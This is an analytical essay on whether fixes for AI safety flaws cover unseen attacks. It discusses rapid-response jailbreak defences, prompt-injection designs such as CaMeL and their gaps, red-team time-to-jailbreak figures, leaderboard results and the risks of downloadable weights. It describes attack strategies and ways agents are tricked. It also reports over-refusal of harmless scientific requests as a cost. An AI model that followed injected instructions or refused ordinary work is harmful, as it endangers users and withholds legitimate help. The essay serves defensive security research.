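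The counts cover only flaws that attackers exploited, each checked for a related earlier patch. They leave out every patch that held, so they don't show that two patches in five fail. If software makers had patched 5,000 flaws in the preceding years and 17 of those patches had left an exploitable variant, the failure rate would be about one in 300. The rise from 25% in 2020 to 41% in 2022 may also reflect Google getting better at recognising variants rather than patches getting worse.

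Google also sees signs that attackers increasingly use the same flaws, and that these are the ones researchers report. This is relevant to Rescorla's question of whether an attacker would have found the flaw anyway. When many attackers depend on one flaw, a complete repair stops them all, but if the repair is incomplete, they all have a good idea of where to look next.

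## When does a fix cover failures it was not built on?

Engineers can't search a trained model for other instances of a flaw, so they have to test a fix on failures they didn't use to build it.

Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, define what such a test should measure. It uses three sets of inputs:

- known failures, which engineers use to build the repair
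- unseen failures of the same type, which they keep back
- benchmark cases, on which the model has to maintain a given level of accuracy

A repair generalises if it also corrects the failures it was not built on while accuracy on the benchmark cases holds up. It is efficient if it needs only a few known failures to do so.

Suppose a driving system misses partly hidden bicycles. Engineers collect 200 pictures of bicycles that it missed, use 100 and keep back the rest. Their benchmark is 10,000 pictures that the system gets right. Three possible changes might score as follows:

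| Change | Known failures corrected | Unseen failures corrected | Benchmark pictures still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise the 100 answers | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Report a bicycle whenever in doubt | 100 | 95 | 8,000 |
| Train on varied pictures of hidden bicycles | 90 | 85 | 9,990 |

Memorising the answers doesn't help with new pictures, and reporting a bicycle whenever the model is uncertain ruins its benchmark score. Training on varied pictures passes the test, even though it corrects the fewest known failures.

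Tanno and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers. They caused errors on purpose by swapping some labels in the training data, for example between cats and dogs. They then used half of the errors to search for the training pictures responsible, and removed those pictures. The classifiers became more accurate on the other half of the errors without getting worse elsewhere.

The result of such a test depends heavily on which failures count as "the same type". KataGo's patches pass if the test uses new games against the original attacker, but fail if it includes the rings that retrained attackers found.

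### One example of each attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume in *Rapid Response* that attackers will keep finding new jailbreaks. They test whether a repair built from very few examples can block a whole family of jailbreaks soon after the developer sees the first one.

Researchers protected three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) with a filter, a separate language model that checks each request before the main model answers. They then attacked them with six known strategies, such as disguising a request as a different task, writing it in code and leading up to it over several messages. The defender saw one successful example of each strategy. Another language model then made up to 1,000 attempts per strategy to write variants of the example that kept its style but asked for different harmful things.

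Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using these variants:

| Defence | Use of the variants | Results on altered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained filter | Trains the filter on them | Best of the five |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match them | Clearly weaker than on unaltered attacks |
| Embedding classifier | Learns to separate their embeddings from those of harmless requests | Clearly weaker than on unaltered attacks |
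| Filter with examples | Shows the filter the five most similar attacks | Held up better than text patterns |
| Added reminder | A language model writes a reminder to attach to requests | Sometimes better than on unaltered attacks |

The retrained filter cut the success rate of new attacks using the same six strategies more than 240-fold. On altered versions of the strategies, it cut the rate more than 15-fold. Text patterns also cut the rate more than 15-fold on the original strategies, but they match wording, so an attacker can evade them by rewording the attack. The retrained filter seems to have learned something more general about each strategy.

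Suppose an attack originally worked on 30% of attempts. An attacker would then need nine independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. The 15-fold cut would lower the success rate to 2% and raise the number of attempts needed to about 150. The 240-fold cut would raise it to about 2,400.

The altered attacks were also a fairly easy test. Peng and colleagues chose the alterations in advance, such as switching to a different code, and did not adjust them after seeing how the defences responded. The 15-fold figure therefore applies to attackers who happen to vary their method, not to those who adapt to the defence. In Go, adapting to the defence raised an attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the defence may be able to design attacks around it. The defender had also seen an example of every strategy in the test, so the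 results are little evidence of how it would handle a seventh strategy.

All five defences made the systems refuse harmless requests more often. The retrained filter caused the smallest increase, perhaps partly because its training included harmless requests from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations that the researchers also used to measure refusals. It might refuse more on a different mix of requests.

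Even a fix that generalises well comes too late to stop the first attack. Peng and colleagues assume that someone detects a successful jailbreak afterwards, and they say rapid response may be inadequate if a single harmful answer can do great damage. Rapid response suits cases where an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer can step in partway through.

### Rapid response in use

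OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a "rapid response loop" for an agent that uses a web browser. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent, letting it try attacks in a simulator and learn from the agent's reactions. When the attacking model found a new class of prompt injection, OpenAI trained the agent to resist that class and released the new version to all users.

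This partly fills the gap in the *Rapid Response* test, because the attacker adapts to the current agent. The attacker also found strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. But the announcement gives no success rates from before and after the repair, so outsiders can't tell how well the new version handles attacks it was not trained on. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

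Anthropic uses the rapid response framework in its production safeguards, according to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). In their tests, tampering with 1% of the training data made a filter block up to 100% of the harmless questions of a chosen kind, while a filter updated with clean data blocked almost no harmless questions. Writing many variants of each example lets a filter learn from a handful of attacks, but it also multiplies the effect of a bad example.

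A defence can also do well against one form of attack and badly against another. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences on six models, compared attacks that use a single message with attacks spread over several. Results on single messages did not predict results on longer conversations for any of the models. Every single-message defence also made things worse in at least one test, and the largest effect in the study was a change for the worse. A test of a repair should therefore include other kinds of attack as well as harmless requests.

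### A fix for a whole class

The repairs discussed so far all rely on examples of failures, but some repairs in conventional software need no examples because they remove what all the failures have in common.

The standard case is SQL injection, an attack on websites that use a database. SQL is the language in which a website sends commands to its database. Suppose a shop's website lets visitors search for a product by name, and a careless programmer builds the search command by pasting in whatever the visitor types. If a visitor types a piece of SQL, the database may run it, and the visitor may be able to read or change everything the database holds.

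An instance-level patch would block phrases that attackers have used before, but attackers could rephrase them. The class-level fix is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the command in advance with a gap for the visitor's text, which the website sends separately. The database treats that text only as a value to look up, whatever it contains. This stops attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and harmless searches still work.

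Such a fix helps only where programmers use it. SQL injection was known by the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010. They became rare after a decade of break-ins led to better default settings, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), an article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

### Why a language model has no equivalent

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in that both make a system treat data as instructions, but David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that both have the same remedy. A database handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce the boundary between them. A language model receives its instructions and the text it is meant to read as one sequence and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it, so there is no boundary inside the model to enforce.

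To defend against prompt injection, developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark which parts of the text are data, or try to detect attacks. David C says all of these add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is. He is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

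This is a strong argument that training can't guarantee safety, but it doesn't rule out that training could make successful attacks rare. People also get instructions and information through the same channel, yet an assistant who reads a letter aloud to an employer rarely follows the instructions in it.

Some models seem to have become much better at resisting attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. With no added protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and never on the newer GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, because their benchmark may not include the strongest attacks. In Gray Swan's competitions, participants broke every model they attacked.

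David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant that an outsider can always trick into misusing its special powers. Engineers should then use ordinary software, which clever wording can't sway, to limit what the assistant can do. For example, an agent reading email from strangers should have no more power than a stranger would.

### Restricting what untrusted text can do

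The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025. It leaves the language model as easy to confuse as before, but is meant to make the confusion harmless.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the notes of Tuesday's meeting to the address in Anna's latest email. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes or the email. It writes a short program: fetch the notes, fetch the email, find the address and send the notes there.
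2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the notes and the email without showing them to the planning model.
3. A second language model reads the email and returns the address. It has no access to tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before it sends the notes, it checks them and the address against the owner's security rules.

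If an attacker hides an instruction to delete the user's files in the notes, the planning model never sees it, and the program has no step that deletes files. But the attacker's text can still affect a value. A hidden instruction in Anna's email might cause the second model to return the attacker's address instead of the right one. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the checks in the fourth step exist for this reason. For example, a rule might forbid sending internal notes to anyone outside the company.

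CaMeL resembles a parameterised query, with the program as the command and the email as a value inserted into it. It is a class-level fix for one kind of harm, because no wording in the email can add a step to the program. Its protection against wrong values is weaker and depends on someone writing good rules.

### Security and lost work

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that, in the original tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email and bank payments, while completing about as many tasks as before. Later tests support the security claim, but most of them found a larger drop in the number of tasks completed.

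In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own design completed 59. The researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own product and had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test, which may have made it fail some tasks.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's security rules halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They also found ways for private information to leak past its record-keeping. Their alternative was about as useful as CaMeL without its rules, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. They used a computer-checked proof to show that it handles data correctly.

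Some of this loss is unavoidable. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, the agent has to take instructions from the email, which CaMeL prevents. Other tasks fail because the planning model has to write its whole program without seeing the data. Stronger models handle this better. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

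Planning without looking first is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since they normally check the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with a branch for each thing that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance that frontier models achieved without this protection. An attacker could not add new actions, but misleading content on the screen could still send an agent down the wrong branch.

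CaMeL's protection also has a gap when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built systems in which a coordinating agent gives jobs to specialised ones, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinator sometimes copied text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another agent, which then treated that text as a trusted request. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every attack that still worked used this gap.

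Making agents send instructions and data to each other separately closed the gap, and no attack then succeeded. Parameterised queries rely on the same separation. Just as programmers have to use a parameterised query every time a website contacts its database, CaMeL has to keep instructions and data separate every time one agent contacts another.

Using only part of CaMeL's design may not reduce attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version on agents that type commands into a computer. This version kept CaMeL's principle of fixing the permitted actions in advance but left out the separate models and the interpreter. It did not measurably reduce successful attacks, whereas using a model trained to resist prompt injection did. The paper limits this conclusion to the version it tested.

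### Conditions for a fix that generalises

A fix is most likely to cover unseen failures when engineers know the cause and can change it, as with SQL injection or KataGo's habit of passing too early. But the most visible defect may not be the cause. In another experiment, Tanno and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the training pictures in several classes. Removing all the noisy pictures corrected few of the classifier's errors on those classes. Their search method mostly selected other pictures, including badly written digits and one picture that had been mislabelled from the start, and removing those worked better.

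When nobody can remove the cause directly, varied training examples help. Peng and colleagues also retrained their filter on the single observed example of each strategy, repeated many times, and about 12% of attacks still succeeded. With the full set of variants, about 1.3% did. The number of variants mattered more than the quality of the model that wrote them, since switching from the weakest model to the strongest reduced successful attacks by only about 40%.

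A narrow task makes it easier to collect enough variety. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attempts to make a chatbot reveal its developer's private instructions. The researchers trained the detector on three of four families of attack, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until each family had been left out once. On average, it caught 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks, and it raised no false alarms. One likely reason is that all the attacks have the same goal, however different their wording. The attacks did not adapt to the detector, though, and each test used only about 1,000 harmless prompts. With so few prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false alarms a day for a service that handles a million harmless prompts daily.

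*AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences for general-purpose agents on more realistic tasks, in which the agent has to adjust its plan as it goes. Most of the defences built on GPT-4o blocked so much legitimate work that the agents became far less useful. The best performer, a model trained to resist prompt injection, completed 53.4% of the tasks. Attacks on it succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% on the AgentDojo benchmark.

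The loss of completed work also has to be acceptable, and that depends on what an attack could do. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, one task in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, and a quarter of those instructions work. An attack then succeeds about once every 40 days. A design that stops every attack but completes 13 fewer tasks in every hundred would lose about 5,200 tasks in that time. This loss is acceptable if an attack could empty a company's bank account, but not if it could only spoil a summary. An operator could also use the restrictive design only for tasks that involve money or private data. If the remaining risk is still too high, David C suggests that the job may not be suitable for a language model.

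## Have successive rounds of patching made AI systems harder to break?

A fix that an attacker can evade may still be worth having if the next attack takes more work. Enough such fixes could make a model too hard for most people to break, even if a determined expert always could. The most direct evidence comes from professional red teams that record how long they take to break each model. For the best-defended models, that time has risen from minutes to hours on a few dangerous subjects. Progress has been much more limited on other subjects and for many other models.

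### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since 2023. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and over seven hours to defeat the second's, about 40 times as long. The institute still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

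In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, adds a comparison within a single model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports a more recent result on hacking requests.

| Model and subject | Expert time needed |
|---|---|
| Earlier model, biology | 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later, biology | more than 7 hours |
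| One model, biology | about 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful subjects | about 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, hacking | 6 hours |

The 40-fold rise compares two different tasks. In the first test, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public. In the second, the expert had to invent one. If that new attack became public before the developer fixed it, other people might also need only minutes to use it. The rise therefore shows that known attacks had stopped working on the second model, as patches are meant to ensure, but not that new attacks had become 40 times harder to invent. The institute doesn't name the two models, so they may not be successive versions of one product.

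The rise also doesn't seem to have continued at that pace. Another 40-fold increase would have raised the time to about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. Breaking GPT-5.5 took six hours, although hacking and biology are too different for a direct comparison. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's documentation for the next model, GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing up to the launch. Some took only hours to find, though the testers had extensive inside access that ordinary attackers lack.

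### Trials of one company's filters

Anthropic has tested several versions of one defence, which shows more clearly what successive repairs achieve. Its constitutional classifiers are filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic writes rules about what is allowed, uses a language model to generate many examples of permitted and forbidden content, and trains the filters on these examples.

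Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two trials of the first-generation classifiers, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes tests of their successor. Testers had to use a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions.

| Trial | Estimated hours of attack | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 183 active participants | more than 3,000 | 0 |
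| Public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants | about 3,700 | 1 |
| Successor system | more than 1,700 | 0 |

The 339 participants in the demonstration are those who got past at least one of its eight questions. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal.

Testers found no universal jailbreaks in the successor in 1,700 hours, but this is only limited evidence of improvement. If its universal jailbreaks were as hard to find as the one in the demonstration, at one per 3,700 hours, testers would still have about a 63% chance of finding none in that time. Better evidence is that they found only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate for any defence Anthropic has tested. One change, which lets the filter read each answer alongside the question, cut successful attempts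 by more than half.

The blogger Simon Willison objected to counting only universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on just some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it considers them the most likely to enable real harm. That focus is reasonable for attackers who need help at every stage of a project, but someone with relevant training may need only one answer.

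The clearest improvement was in reducing unnecessary refusals and added computation. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computation. The next version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Its successor refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use and adds about 1% to computation. It adds so little because a simple check of the model's internal signals screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a filter that needs more computation. These reductions also help security, since a company is more likely to keep a defence switched on if customers barely notice it.

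Some customers encounter refusals much more often than others. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports tests of Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, on difficult science questions. It scored 93% when an older model answered the questions it refused, but 56% when refusals counted as failures. Most conversations don't involve advanced biology or chemistry, so the average refusal rate can be low even if the model often refuses scientists' requests. For this reason, a safety index launched in December and described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) gives models credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones.

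### What it means for a model to have held

To compare companies, the same test has to be used for all of them. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit whose staff include some of the people who attacked KataGo, published such a test in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,500 attacks on each model, made up of 1,000 random combinations of known methods and 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five areas (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and hacking threats). An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area.

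| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

None of these 1,500 attacks met the 75% threshold on the first two models. Even if one random attack in every 1,000 worked on a model, there would be about a 37% chance that 1,000 of them all failed. The threshold was also stricter than it sounds, because the automatic grader missed about 24% of the successful answers in a sample that people checked. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and would not count.

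More importantly, the attacks were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack according to how the model responds, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. These methods can be especially effective against well-defended models, and adaptive attackers defeated most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested. The $14,000 is therefore an estimate for someone searching at random with FAR.AI's tools, and a skilled attacker might spend much less.

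GPT-5.5 also withstood FAR.AI's test, although the UK institute had already broken its hacking safeguards in six hours. The two results are compatible because OpenAI updated those safeguards between the tests. FAR.AI may have tested a system whose known holes had been closed, or its fixed attacks may have been too weak to find the remaining ones.

Knowing what tends to work helped attackers a lot against the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The expert did best in the same areas as the random search, which suggests that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively instead of finding new ones.

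Repairs seem to have carried over between model generations more at some companies than at others. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, withstood the same test. The expert had found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 had none of these, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas, so its developer had apparently fixed only biology. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), every weakness that FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against.

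FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear, but in November its announcement still gave the July results. In August, F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* (2026) gave a ranking similar to FAR.AI's, with Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers models released since then. It puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with biological weapons at 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 tries on Astra and 11 on Neon. The tracker's figures are for single successes rather than universal jailbreaks, so they can't show whether the newer models would have withstood FAR.AI's test.

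### Why the cost has risen

An AI system could become harder to break because the model itself is more robust or because of filters placed around it. Anthropic's tests suggest that the filters are responsible. In a set of 10,000 computer-generated attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The UK AI Security Institute found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. It attributes most of the progress to the money and work that companies put into defences, including both filters and better safety training.

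This distinction makes little difference to someone attacking a product over the internet, who has to get past the whole system. Such an attacker also faces obstacles that some trials leave out. During the public demonstration, Anthropic did not update its filters and gave participants an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough. In ordinary use, a company can investigate or ban accounts that keep setting off its filters, and an attacker may have no safe way to check an answer. The hours recorded in the demonstration may therefore understate the effort a real attacker would need. However, filters and bans cannot stop an attacker who has a private copy of the model.

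Protection also covers only a few subjects. Davies attributes the gap between five hours for biology and ten minutes for other subjects to companies' deliberate investment in blocking a narrow set of requests. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, since help with a biological weapon could do far more harm than most other answers. But it makes the biology figure a poor guide to how hard the same model is to break in general.

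Changes in the testers could distort the trend in either direction. The UK institute's red team has more skill and better tools than when it started, so a rise in the time it needs probably understates how much defences have improved. If a company hires less skilled testers for its second trial than for its first, an unchanged defence could look better. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

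Automation makes expert hours a less useful measure of how hard a system is to break. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's red team using an algorithm that sends a model thousands of prompts until one works. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. An expert might spend one hour starting such a search and let computers finish it, so the recorded time could fall even as the total resources needed for an attack rose. Defenders can automate the search too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports more than 700,000 hours of processor time spent looking for universal jailbreaks.

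After accounting for these explanations, a narrow improvement remains. Publicly known attacks that once worked in minutes now fail against the best-defended products on the subjects developers care about most. There is much weaker evidence that new attacks keep getting harder for experts to invent.

### Who receives the patch

When a company runs a model on its own computers, a repair reaches every user at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted it because of a jailbreak related to hacking. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the problem had been addressed by the time the model returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Nobody could keep using the old version in the meantime. FAR.AI ran its test about two weeks later, so its good result applies to the repaired model.

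Downloadable models are different because anyone can keep a copy of the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. If the developer releases a safer version, an attacker has no reason to install it. Someone with the weights can also switch off any filters and cheaply remove the model's training to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute has therefore seen less progress in defending these models.

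Developers of downloadable models don't always fix known flaws in new versions either. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. Low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time across the dangerous subjects tested. DeepSeek could have blocked that jailbreak before releasing the weights, but it can't block it in copies people have already downloaded.

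One alternative is to remove dangerous knowledge from a model's training data. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this worked well for downloadable models of proteins, with little damage to their other abilities. But the protection did not necessarily survive further training, which anyone with the weights can do.

Good defences on hosted models therefore give defenders time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a hosted model gains a dangerous ability in January and its safeguards hold, a downloadable model with a similar ability might appear between May and August. Defenders can use those months to repair vulnerable software, for example,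 but patching the hosted model again won't delay the downloadable one.

### Who learns of a flaw first

A patch also helps more if the developer learns of the flaw before attackers do. The UK institute reports its findings privately to developers. Its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI gave companies its full report before publishing a version without the details attackers could use.

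Private disclosure suits hosted models particularly well. In Rescorla's example, disclosure was worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery was above 80%, because announcing the flaw led to $1 million of damage. If a company repairs a hosted model before anyone announces the flaw, that damage might fall to $10,000, and disclosure would be worthwhile if that chance was above about 4%. For downloadable weights, a public announcement can help attackers for as long as people keep the old copies.

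Bug bounties give people outside the company a reason to report what they find. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four winners of its public demonstration, or about $15 for each hour that the 339 participants spent. Paying only for success makes searching cheap, but someone who could earn more by using or selling a jailbreak may not report it.

Reporting an attack only to the company whose model it defeated makes that company's customers safer but may leave other companies' customers vulnerable. In Gray Swan's competitions, attacks that beat the most resistant models often worked on models from other developers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists sharing information about incidents among the field's ten most important priorities, based on experts' scores.

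Outsiders also need to be able to check the repairs. After the UK institute broke GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, OpenAI made several updates, but the institute couldn't confirm that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.
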